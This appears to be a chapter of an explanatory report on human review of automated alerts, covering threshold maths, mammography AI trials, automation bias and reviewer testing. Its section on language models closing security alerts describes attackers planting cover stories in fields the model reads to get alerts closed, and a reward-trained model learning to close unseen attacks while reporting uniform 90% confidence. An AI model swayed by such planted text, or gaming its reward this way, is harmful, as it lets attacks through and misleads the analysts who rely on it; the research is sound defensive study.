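| Detector's false-alarm rate | Blocks without a reviewer | Blocks with a reviewer | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 14.3 attacks, 50 harmless | 12.1 attacks, 5 harmless | 5 hours |
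| 0.5% | 18 attacks, 500 harmless | 15.3 attacks, 50 harmless | 43 hours |
| 1% | 18.7 attacks, 1,000 harmless | 15.9 attacks, 100 harmless | 85 hours |

If the software acts alone, the 0.05% setting is the best that meets the limit. If the university adds a reviewer without changing the threshold, the system stops two fewer attacks a day, because the reviewer can reject alerts but cannot add any. The detector should therefore send more alerts. At 0.5%, the system with a reviewer stops 15.3 attacks and makes 50 wrongful blocks, as many as the software alone makes at 0.05%.

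The gain is only one more attack caught a day for 43 hours of review. An organisation might reasonably decide the reviewers' time would be better spent improving the detector. It might also keep the strict threshold and use the reviewer mainly to protect harmless users, which cuts wrongful blocks from 50 to 5 with 5 hours of work.

The reviewer's error rates would probably differ across these settings, since the number of alerts and the share that are real both change. Sorkin and Woods found that the whole system's performance is very sensitive to how the person monitors, and recommended setting the threshold with the person's workload in mind. Their finding comes from mathematical analysis, so a team still has to measure how its own reviewers respond to a new threshold.

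### When both make the same mistakes

Sorkin and Woods also allowed for correlation between the machine's errors and the person's, which happens when both rely on the same evidence. If a detector counts failed logins and the analyst sees only that count, the harmless gateway that misled the detector is likely to mislead the analyst too.

Suppose a machine and a person are equally good at separating attacks from harmless events, and somebody combines their evidence perfectly. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the combined d′ is:

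d′ × √(2/(1 + ρ))

With no correlation, the pair's d′ is 41% higher than either one's alone. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 15% higher, and with a correlation of 1 it is no higher.

If reviewers tend to make the same errors as the detector, testing them on randomly chosen events can also be misleading. A reviewer might mistake only 1% of randomly chosen harmless events for attacks, but 10% of the harmless events that the detector flagged, because those look most like attacks. The team should measure its reviewers on flagged events, and the alert system's 85% and 10% figures are assumed to be rates for such events. To reduce the correlation between the reviewers' errors and the detector's, the team can give reviewers evidence that the detector does not use, such as the exam timetable or calls to the help desk.

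Experiments suggest that people get less from a machine's advice than they could in theory. Bartlett and McCarley asked people to judge whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. They compared the results with seven models of how two decision makers might combine their judgements. People's performance was closest to the two least efficient models and well below the theoretical best. In one very inefficient model, the person settles every disagreement with the aid by tossing a coin.

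Showing the strength of the aid's evidence as well as its answer did not improve the results, so analysts may not do better if the screen displays the detector's score. But the participants judged every image themselves and had no information the aid lacked, whereas an analyst can look up who owns an address.

Researchers also disagree about how many false alarms are acceptable. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe interpret Sorkin and Woods as showing that a person working with an automated alert may outperform the person alone only if false alarms are fairly rare. But in their own experiments, student pilots who watched for conflicting aircraft while doing a tracking task did better with a system that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that gave equal numbers of each. Misses seem to have harmed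 performance more than false alarms did. About half of the aircraft in these experiments posed a real conflict, so the result offers little guidance for a system in which one event in 5,000 is an attack.

### Rules for routing cases

The designs discussed so far send the reviewer every alert or none. If the software can estimate how likely each alert is to be real, it can also select which ones need a person. A common design sets two thresholds for that estimate. The software acts on alerts above the upper threshold, closes those below the lower one and sends the rest to a reviewer.

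The costs from the comparison of checkpoint positions can supply both thresholds. An attack that nobody stops costs 100 units, a wrongful block costs 2 and a review costs 0.1. An attack does 20 units of harm while it waits for approval. If p is the chance that a particular alert is real, the expected losses are:

- close the alert: 100p;
- block the address without review: 2(1 − p);
- send the alert to an approval gate: 32p + 0.2(1 − p) + 0.1.

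The 32 is the average loss from a real attack at the gate, including the 15% that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The 0.2 is the average loss from the 10% of false alerts that the reviewer wrongly approves. Comparing the three expressions gives the first row of the table. The second row repeats the calculation for a block that cuts off two hundred people and causes a loss of 400 units if it is wrong.

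| Effect of the block | Close without review | Send to a reviewer | Block without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user | Below 0.44% | 0.44% to 5% | Above 5% |
| Two hundred users | Below 37% | 37% to 92% | Above 92% |

For a single user, the software should act without review, even though the alert may have only a 6% chance of being real. An unstopped attack does fifty times as much harm as a wrongful block, so waiting for a person would do more harm than acting immediately. For the shared gateway, the software needs to be nearly certain before it blocks. It should close even an alert with a 30% chance of being real, because the only alternative in this calculation is a block that would do more damage than the attack.

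C. K. Chow derived an earlier rule of this kind in 1957, in work on machines that read printed characters, and analysed it further in 1970. If a misclassified character carries a penalty of 1 and an unclassified one a penalty of t, the machine should leave a character unclassified whenever its most likely answer has a probability below 1 − t. With t at 0.1, a machine that sorts alerts into real and false would classify an alert only when one of the two labels was at least 90% probable. Chow proved that no other rule makes fewer errors while leaving the same number of cases unclassified.

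Chow's rule gives every refusal the same penalty, but a reviewer may be excellent at recognising a shared gateway and no better than the software at recognising a new kind of attack. Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed in 2018, accounts for this by training the software on the reviewer's past decisions as well as on the correct answers. In the simplest version, the software sends a case to the reviewer only if the reviewer is more likely than the software to get it right.

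When reviewers don't have time for every case they would judge better than the software, the software should rank cases by how much a review is expected to reduce the loss, and send as many from the top of the list as the reviewers can handle. If some cases take longer than others, it should rank them by the expected reduction per minute of review.

With the costs for a single user, a review saves the most, about 1 unit, when the alert has about a 2% chance of being real, because the choice between blocking and closing is closest there. If reviewers have time only for cases where a review saves at least half a unit, the range to send them narrows from 0.44%–5% to about 1.2%–3.6%. A queue that puts the most likely attacks first would give reviewers cases that the software could have handled alone, though that order is still sensible if the software isn't allowed to act without a person.

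These rules need accurate probabilities, which are hard to obtain. Even if software gives attacks higher scores than harmless events, the events it scores at 2% may not be attacks 2% of the time. Learning to defer also needs reviewers' decisions on a wide range of cases, including those the software would normally handle itself, and may need retraining when the staff change. Ndichu and colleagues list learning to defer among the techniques for sorting security alerts, but few of the 87 main studies in their survey provide evidence from working security centres.

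### Breast screening

Breast screening offers better evidence, because researchers can follow the women afterwards to find out which cancers the screening missed. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram separately. They discuss doubtful cases and recall some women for further tests. Programmes can use AI to decide which mammograms need both readers, to mark those that are probably normal, or to replace one of the readers.

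The Swedish MASAI trial tested the first of these uses. Between 2021 and 2022, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for higher scores the software also marked suspicious areas on the image.

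In the German PRAIM study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, two radiologists still read every mammogram. AI software labelled more than half of the mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software prompted the radiologist to look again.

| Result | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, standard | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, standard |
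|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled for tests | 2.1% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% | 17.9% | 14.9% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | Two per woman | Two per woman |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | Not reported | Not reported |

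In MASAI, radiologists using AI detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The 44% refers to readings, not hours, so the time saved may differ. In PRAIM, radiologists using AI detected about 18% more cancers without recalling more women. The number of readings did not fall, but radiologists spent roughly 40% less time on mammograms the software labelled normal.

Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. They include cancers that the readers missed and cancers that grew quickly afterwards. In *The Lancet* in 2026, after two years of follow-up, the MASAI researchers reported 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, a reduction of 12%. The confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial therefore met its goal of showing that AI did not increase interval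 cancers by more than 20%, but it did not show that AI reduced them.

The same publication reported that sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening detected, was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, while specificity was 98.5% in both. Sensitivity can rise because screening finds dangerous cancers earlier or because it finds cancers that would never have caused harm. The AI group had 76 more detected cancers but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Of the 76, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Later screening rounds should show how many of the additional cancers were simply found earlier.

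MASAI provides stronger evidence of cause than PRAIM because it was randomised. In PRAIM, radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each mammogram, so the researchers had to adjust statistically for differences between the groups. But MASAI used one AI product in one country. It also cannot separate the benefit of sending high-risk mammograms to two readers from the effect of showing radiologists the software's assessment, which may sway their judgement.

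PRAIM's safety net shows how a programme can catch errors that a checkpoint behind a detector would miss. The radiologist and the software both examined every mammogram, so each could find cancers that the other had missed. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also questioned some mammograms that the software had labelled normal, and found 20 cancers. These missed cancers are a reason not to let this software close cases alone, although a programme would have to weigh them against what radiologists could do with the time saved.

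The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study examined replacing one of two radiologists with AI. Two radiologists and an AI system read mammograms from about 55,600 women, and the researchers compared different pairs of readers. One radiologist with the AI detected 261 cancers, while the two radiologists detected 250. In both this arrangement and MASAI's, at least one person still looked at every mammogram. None of these studies tested letting software dismiss cases that no person had seen, so they support reducing human attention to low-risk cases but not eliminating it.

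### Letting a language model close security alerts

In Canale's simulated company, a language model closed the alerts it judged benign without a human seeing them. Canale tested two Google models, the small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the larger Gemini 4.

Each removed about 90% of the false alerts, cutting them from 32.7 a day to about 3. But each also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts that contained evidence of an attack. Some of the attacks had set off several alerts and still had at least one open, but 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks (31% to 44%) were left with none.

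At these rates, a reviewer for the alert system would see about 50 false alerts and 10 to 12 real ones a day. Review time would fall from 43 hours to about 5, but the system would stop 5 to 7 fewer attacks a day. The model removes about the same share of false alerts as the human reviewer, but it wrongly rejects more of the real ones. The reviewer rejects only 15% of them, a difference that can't be seen from how much the model shortens the queue.

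Canale then let the model close an alert only if its confidence was at least 90% and the detection software's risk score for the alert was below 0.9. With these limits, the small model left 11 attacks without an alert instead of 17, and false alerts rose from 2.7 to 7.3 a day.

An attacker can also write text that the model will read. Canale had another model write cover stories for fields that an attacker controls, such as a command line that described a debugging tool as approved for an urgent repair. After each attempt, the attacker learned whether the alert had been closed and could try again. Among attacks that the small model had not already closed, it closed 22% after the first attempt and 56% within eight. The limits reduced the eight-attempt figure to 30%. Gemini 4 was less vulnerable, closing 17% after one attempt and no more within four.

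A third design limited in advance which alerts the model, Gemini 4, could close. Rare and severe signals, and all alerts with a risk score of at least 0.9, went straight to analysts. The model could close other alerts only with at least 90% confidence. Over three simulations, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict. The verdict mattered for the other 25, and the model kept at least one alert for each. False alerts fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

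The design's results came partly from its fixed policy and partly from better detectors, which combined signals from connected accounts, devices and services. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but each of those attacks still had another alert open. In one simulation, the system kept 37% of all attacks when Gemini 4 reviewed alerts from the simpler detection method and 67% when it reviewed alerts from the better one, with the same number of false alerts. The limits on closing alerts stopped four attacks from being missed across the three simulations. Sending high-risk alerts to analysts before the model read them, instead of overruling the model afterwards, reduced calls to the model by 19% without changing any decisions.

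The perfect record did not last. In three new simulations, the model left four attacks without an alert.

Canale also used rewards to train a smaller model to sort alerts. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alert and lost 1 for closing a real one. Sending an alert to review earned half a point if it was real and nothing if it was false. With these rewards, closing an alert earns more on average than sending it to review whenever its chance of being real is below 40%, whereas the alert system's costs for a single user put that threshold at 0.44%. In all six training runs, the model became more likely to close attacks of kinds it had not seen in training. Canale suggests that the rewards caused this. Because the model reported 90% confidence in every answer, Canale could not test this explanation directly, and a rule based on the model's stated confidence gave no protection.

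Most of the missed attacks never reached the language model. In the first three simulations, the complete system found 113 of 128 attacks of the types Canale had used to tune the detection rules, but only 14 of 81 attacks of other types. The detectors missed the other 67, so a better model or a more careful reviewer could not have caught them.

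## How a checkpoint changes judgement

In the calculations so far, the reviewer always passes 85% of real alerts and 10% of false ones. In practice, both rates can vary between checkpoints, depending on how often the alerts are real, whether the reviewer sees the machine's answer before reaching their own, and whether a colleague will check the same alert.

### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

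In papers published in 2001 and 2004, the human factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on a warning system. Compliance means acting on an alert. Reliance means carrying on as normal while the system is silent. A driver complies with a collision warning by braking, and relies on the system when glancing at the radio because no warning has sounded.

In the simplest account, false alarms reduce compliance because people learn that an alert often means nothing, while misses reduce reliance because people learn to keep checking for themselves when the system is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this in 2007 with students who monitored a system while doing a tracking task. Misses mainly affected reliance, as expected, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance and hurt overall performance more. In Wickens and Colcombe's earlier cockpit experiments,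 student pilots did better with extra false alarms than with extra misses, so designers can't assume that one kind of error always does more harm.

In the alert system, an analyst sees about 500 false alarms a day but learns of a missed attack only if it is discovered some other way. Experience will therefore reduce compliance much faster than reliance. Reliance is also reasonable for any single event, since only two of the 99,480 unflagged events are attacks, although those two are a tenth of all attacks.

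The cry-wolf effect is a loss of compliance after many false alarms. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. This is a poor strategy if the alarms all look alike, because someone who ignores three quarters of them at random also ignores three quarters of the true ones. An analyst who passed 3.5% of alerts at random would stop fewer than one attack a day.

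Analysts can investigate alerts, so they are more likely to save effort selectively. Ndichu and colleagues describe analysts who suppress whole categories of alerts, skim by severity, or rely too heavily on their tools' severity scores. Attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots.

False alarms don't always make people less responsive to true alerts. In 2009, Wickens and colleagues examined 495 conflict alerts from US air traffic control, of which 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded to them late. Controllers were watching the traffic themselves, so they had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. An analyst who sees only flagged events can't spot problems independently of the alerts.

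### When real threats are rare

People also miss more threats when threats are rare, even if they examine every case. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), participants looked for a tool among overlapping pictures of objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when one display in a hundred did. They also decided much faster that a display contained no tool when tools were rare.

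The same thing happens to experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of 14 hospital radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, which raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, so that half the mammograms showed cancer, they missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in routine work.

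The radiologists knew that the later session was a study, so rarity was not the only difference. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, because the radiologists should have tried harder when the cases looked like real patients. People may miss even rarer targets more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for illegal items. They spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

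*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one (a higher threshold), but their ability to distinguish targets from other things (d′ in signal detection theory) did not reliably change. The average shift in threshold was large but may be an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts.

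The alert system's reviewer has a d′ of about 2.3. Suppose the reviewer becomes stricter because real alerts are rare, and passes only 70% of them. With the same d′, the reviewer would wrongly pass about 3.6% of false alerts instead of 10%. Each day, the system would stop 2.7 fewer attacks and make about 32 fewer wrongful blocks. With the costs used earlier for an approval gate, the additional missed attacks would cost 216 units, while the avoided blocks would save only 64.

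This strictness makes sense for a reviewer who only wants to be right as often as possible. When 3.5% of alerts are real, that reviewer should pass an alert only if the evidence is at least about 28 times as likely to come from an attack as from a harmless event. But rejecting a real alert adds 80 units of loss, while passing a false one adds 2. Accounting for these losses lowers the required ratio from 28 to about 0.7, so the reviewer should pass even some alerts whose evidence slightly favours a harmless cause.

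A checkpoint's position determines what share of the cases a reviewer sees there are real attacks. Attacks make up 0.02% of all events, 3.5% of alerts, and 23% of the alerts that the first reviewer passes on. The same person may therefore need stronger evidence to call an alert an attack as the first reviewer than as the second.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) suggests how large this effect could be. The study used mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. In the original screening, where cancer was rare, radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. Radiologists who read the study set, where cancer was common, recalled 81% and cleared 67%. They were not the original radiologists and could not see earlier images, so prevalence may not explain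 the whole difference. Still, if an automated filter removes many harmless alerts before analysts see them, the analysts may become more likely to treat the remaining harmless alerts as threats.

Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right, because most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Feedback summaries after a block of cases had no reliable effect, but those results came from a single publication. A screen that confirms each false alarm as soon as an analyst closes it could shift the analyst's threshold in a similar way.

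### Following the machine's answer

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An operator makes an error of omission by relying on the absence of an alert when something is wrong, and an error of commission by complying with the machine's advice when that advice is wrong.

In a 1999 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students did a simulated flying task that included watching gauges, and some of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The gauges were always right, and the aid usually was. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

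Time pressure makes such errors more likely because checking takes time. In a 2004 paper on time-critical decision aids, Cummings accepted high levels of automation for rigid tasks in which the system rarely fails. She advised against them in air traffic control and military command, where conditions change quickly and no aid can be perfectly reliable. This advice is hard to follow in the fastest cases, because a person may be too slow to decide unaided.

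Professionals make these errors too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
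|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap probably overstates the effect on ordinary practice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI system was simulated. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers also acknowledged that they had not compared the results with readings done without AI. Some of the gap could therefore come from differences between the mammograms.

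AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes a smaller experiment in which ten readers interpreted 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Eye-tracking showed slightly fewer and shorter fixations on those cases when they used the tool.

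The readers did not make more errors of commission, however. On 14 cases without cancer that the AI had wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. In one of these cases, six readers recalled the woman without AI, but only two did with it. The AI's marks carried suspicion scores of 10% to 35%, and these low scores may have reassured the readers.

The readers in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues moved in the same direction. When they reread the half-cancer list with AI, their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%, so both of the readers' figures moved towards the AI's. The readers changed 168 individual assessments from positive to negative, about two thirds of them correctly, and only 6 from negative to positive. A designer who sets the threshold of such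 an aid therefore also partly sets the reader's threshold.

Experience seems to help, but how much varies between studies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings on brain scans reduced inexperienced readers' "unremarkable" ratings from 19 of 30 to 7 of 30. Very experienced readers gave 19 such ratings with and without AI. In Dratsch's experiment, even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

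### When an aid is worse than none

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon estimated how reliable a diagnostic aid has to be before it helps. They took 35 comparisons from 20 studies and fitted a line relating an aid's reliability to the change in people's performance. The line crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of about 70%, though the break-even point could plausibly lie anywhere from 56% to 84%. Reliability mattered more when workload was high.

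The result suggests that people keep depending on a poor aid, perhaps because they are too busy to do the whole task themselves. In principle, they could ignore the aid and perform as well as they would without it.

The 70% figure is hard to apply to detectors of rare events. The alert system's detector classifies about 99.5% of events correctly, which is above the break-even point, but only 3.5% of its alerts are real, which is below it. Working without the detector is not an option, because people would have to examine 100,000 events a day. The figure is also unsuitable for software that advises analysts whether to pass an alert, because a program that recommended rejecting every alert would be right 96.5% of the time and would stop no attacks. The team has to compare analysts' hit and false-alarm rates with and without the advice.

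### Who answers first

Most systems show the machine's answer first, as Dratsch's experiment did. Designers can instead ask for the person's answer before revealing the machine's, or have both answer independently and resolve any disagreement.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested the second order in 2021, in an online experiment with 199 people who chose ingredient substitutions to make meals healthier. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to request it. Together, these three designs reduced but did not eliminate reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with showing a suggestion and explanation immediately. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

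Fogliato and colleagues compared the orders more directly in 2022, with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first can therefore protect a reviewer from bad advice but also lead them to reject good advice. Whether answering first helps overall depends on how often the AI corrects the reviewer and how often it misleads them.

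People also revise their first answers for different reasons. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) reports the reasons radiology residents gave for changing an assessment after seeing the AI's output. When they changed the rating, some said they had noticed a finding they had overlooked, and others said they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, they mainly cited trust in the AI. A checkpoint could record whether an analyst who changes an answer can point to new evidence.

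Asking for a provisional answer did not slow the radiologists in Fogliato's study, but even a small delay could matter in a busy queue. If recording and revising an answer adds 30 seconds to each alert, two reviewers are busy 99% of the time, and the average wait rises from 21 minutes to more than four hours. With three reviewers, the wait rises only from 1.5 to 2.3 minutes.

In the ScreenTrustCAD breast screening study, the AI and the radiologists gave independent answers, and a consensus discussion settled which women to recall. Dembrower and colleagues reported in 2025 that, after discussion, radiologists recalled 4.6% of women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist. Of the recalled women, 22% in the AI group had cancer, compared with 3.4% in the other group. Multiplying these figures gives about 1 cancer per 100 AI-only flags and 0.5 per 100 flags from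 a single radiologist. The radiologists therefore seem to have been too sceptical of the AI's flags, which is the opposite of automation bias. People may weigh conflicting answers unfairly even when those answers were reached independently.

The checkpoint's position affects whether a reviewer can judge a case before learning what the software decided. At an approval gate, the software can hide its recommendation until the analyst answers, although the analyst still knows that the detector flagged the case. In an after-action review, the software has already acted, which reveals its decision. A team could hide that decision by mixing in cases where the software did not act and asking the reviewer what should have happened in each. The additional cases would take more of the reviewer's time, and a wrongful block would last longer as a result.

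### What an approval rate shows

Repetition dulls attention. In a 2015 brain-imaging experiment on computer security warnings, Anderson and colleagues found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply as early as the second time people saw the same warning. Users approved 93% of the permission requests from Anthropic's coding agent, possibly out of habit, though the rate alone doesn't establish that.

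But a high approval rate could also mean that most requests deserve approval. Suppose 2% of an agent's requests are dangerous. A careful user rejects 90% of these and about 5% of the harmless ones, perhaps because their plans changed. A careless user rejects 7% of all requests at random. Both users approve about 93% of requests, but the careless user stops only 7% of the dangerous ones.

The same 93% approval rate would be alarming in the alert system, where the reviewer passes only about 13% of alerts. An analyst who approved proposed blocks at that rate would be approving more than nine in ten of the false ones. An approval rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of requests should have been approved. Anthropic's figure also cannot include decisions from sessions in which users had turned approvals off.

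The time a user takes over each request adds some information. Approval within a second is suspicious for a long, unfamiliar command but may be sensible for a familiar test command.

### Seeded test cases

A team can distinguish the careful user from the careless one by inserting cases with known answers into the ordinary queue and recording what each user does. If a user approves one of these seeded cases, the software must intercept the action so that it has no real effect. Some seeded cases should be harmless, because otherwise a user who rejected everything would get a perfect score. If 20 of the seeded cases are dangerous, the careful user in the example will stop about 18 and the careless one will stop 1 or 2.

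Measuring accuracy precisely takes more cases. With 100 seeded attacks, a team could estimate a hit rate of 85% to within about 7 percentage points. In the alert system, spreading these over a month at three or four a day would add about 17 minutes of review time daily. It would raise the share of alerts that are real or simulated attacks only from 3.5% to 4.1%, so the test would hardly change the conditions it measures.

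Seeded test cases also have to look genuine. Evans and colleagues gave their inserted mammograms fictitious names, dates of birth and reference numbers, and no radiologist reported recognising one. The radiologists had consented to take part, and learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file an abnormal report. The researchers suggest that hospitals could use the method routinely to check quality.

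Airports already do something similar. Many countries require a system that projects a fake weapon or explosive into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below the standard must take remedial training.

Becker and colleagues tested whether seeds can also improve detection. In their first experiment, students looked for a letter T among Ls. In the control block, 10% of the 250 trials contained a T. The other block added 50 test trials with feedback, either scattered among the ordinary trials or grouped in the middle. Both arrangements improved detection in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Later experiments suggested that the seeds worked by making targets seem more common, and that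 the feedback alone did not explain the benefit.

A security team could not easily copy this, because adding seeds in the same proportion would mean about 100 more alerts a day, or nearly nine hours of review. The benefit also depended on how similar the seeds were to the real targets. When the students looked for two different letters, the seeds helped most with the letter that appeared in them most often. Simulated password guessing might therefore do little to help analysts recognise a stolen session or a malicious update.

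The evidence for using seeded test cases to measure reviewers is stronger than the evidence for using them to make reviewers more accurate. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews earlier work by Wolfe and others in which bursts of common targets with feedback improved detection but also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

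### Adding a second person

A second reviewer should catch some of the attacks the first dismisses, if either can trigger a block. But the earlier calculation of this benefit assumed that each reviewer works as hard as they would alone.

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt compared individuals with two-person crews in a simulated flying task. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid did not announce and to follow its wrong directives. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong directives but no less likely to miss unannounced events, possibly because a wrong directive gives people something to check.

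The crews worked together, so the same aid could mislead both members at once. In 2018, Cymek examined a different problem, the reduced effort that psychologists call social loafing. People monitored a highly reliable automated system either alone or as one of two redundant monitors. Those who shared the responsibility checked less and found fewer failures. Even the combined results of both monitors were no better than those of one person working alone.

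Moderate loafing is enough to cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. If knowing that a colleague is also reviewing the alerts lowers each reviewer's hit rate from 85% to about 61%, the two together pass about 85% of real alerts, the same as one reviewer working alone, and the organisation pays for twice the work.

Becker and colleagues cite one visual search study in which a second searcher reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which a second searcher did not. A team can limit loafing by hiding the first reviewer's answer, scoring each reviewer separately, and not revealing which cases will get a second review. It can test whether these measures work by seeding test cases into both the single-review and double-review queues.

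### Accountability, explanations and raw evidence

Accountability can reduce automation bias, depending on what people are accountable for. In a separate experiment from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their performance. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission than the others. Accountability for other goals, such as responding quickly, did not have this benefit. Judging analysts by how many alerts they close might therefore not reduce these errors.

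The effect was weaker in a 1998 study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. Telling pilots they were accountable made no clear difference, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Dratsch, quoted by RSNA, also recommends making users feel accountable for their decisions, although his experiment did not test this.

Explanations have had mixed results. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explaining an AI's recommendation made people more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations reduced overreliance when they made a hard answer much easier to check. In their experiments, people solved mazes with help from an AI, and a path drawn through the maze let them see quickly whether the answer worked. In the alert system, "unusual login behaviour" is the kind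 of explanation that makes an analyst more likely to accept an alert without making it easier to check. "Fifty failures for one account, all with the same old password" is closer to the drawn path, because the analyst can verify it in the log.

People need access to the raw evidence for this kind of check, but they can open it without taking it in. In the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, although the researchers had told them to check. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 who followed the aid had opened all the readings that would have shown them it was wrong. They spent no longer than usual on each reading, while students who noticed the error slowed down.

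A second experiment with 88 students helped to explain this. As soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown. Of the eleven students who accepted it, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, four could not correctly recall what they had seen, and three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it was low. An audit log showing that an analyst opened the evidence therefore does not prove that they considered it.

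Direct experience of a failure worked better than a warning. Half of the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and 4.5% of them followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 20.4% of the other half. The early failure also led students to check more of the necessary readings throughout the session, 97.4% compared with 92.0%. Their trust in the aid gradually recovered as it gave correct answers, but their checking did not decline. The session lasted at most about two hours, so the experiment cannot show whether an analyst would still check as carefully months later.

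## How a checkpoint changes the operator's job

An operator who spends months at a human checkpoint gets better at the tasks the job requires, while their unused skills decline. Most experiments on reviewers' judgement last only a few hours, too short to show these changes. The best-known account of the problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which argued that automating a process plant, such as a chemical works, can add to operator problems instead of removing them.

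### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them the tasks nobody has worked out how to automate. Operators then mostly watch the automation and take over, or call someone more experienced, when it goes wrong.

Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. This skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. The operator also needs to understand the plant well enough to invent a response to an unfamiliar fault. People gain this understanding by acting and seeing the results, and they recall it less easily if they rarely use it.

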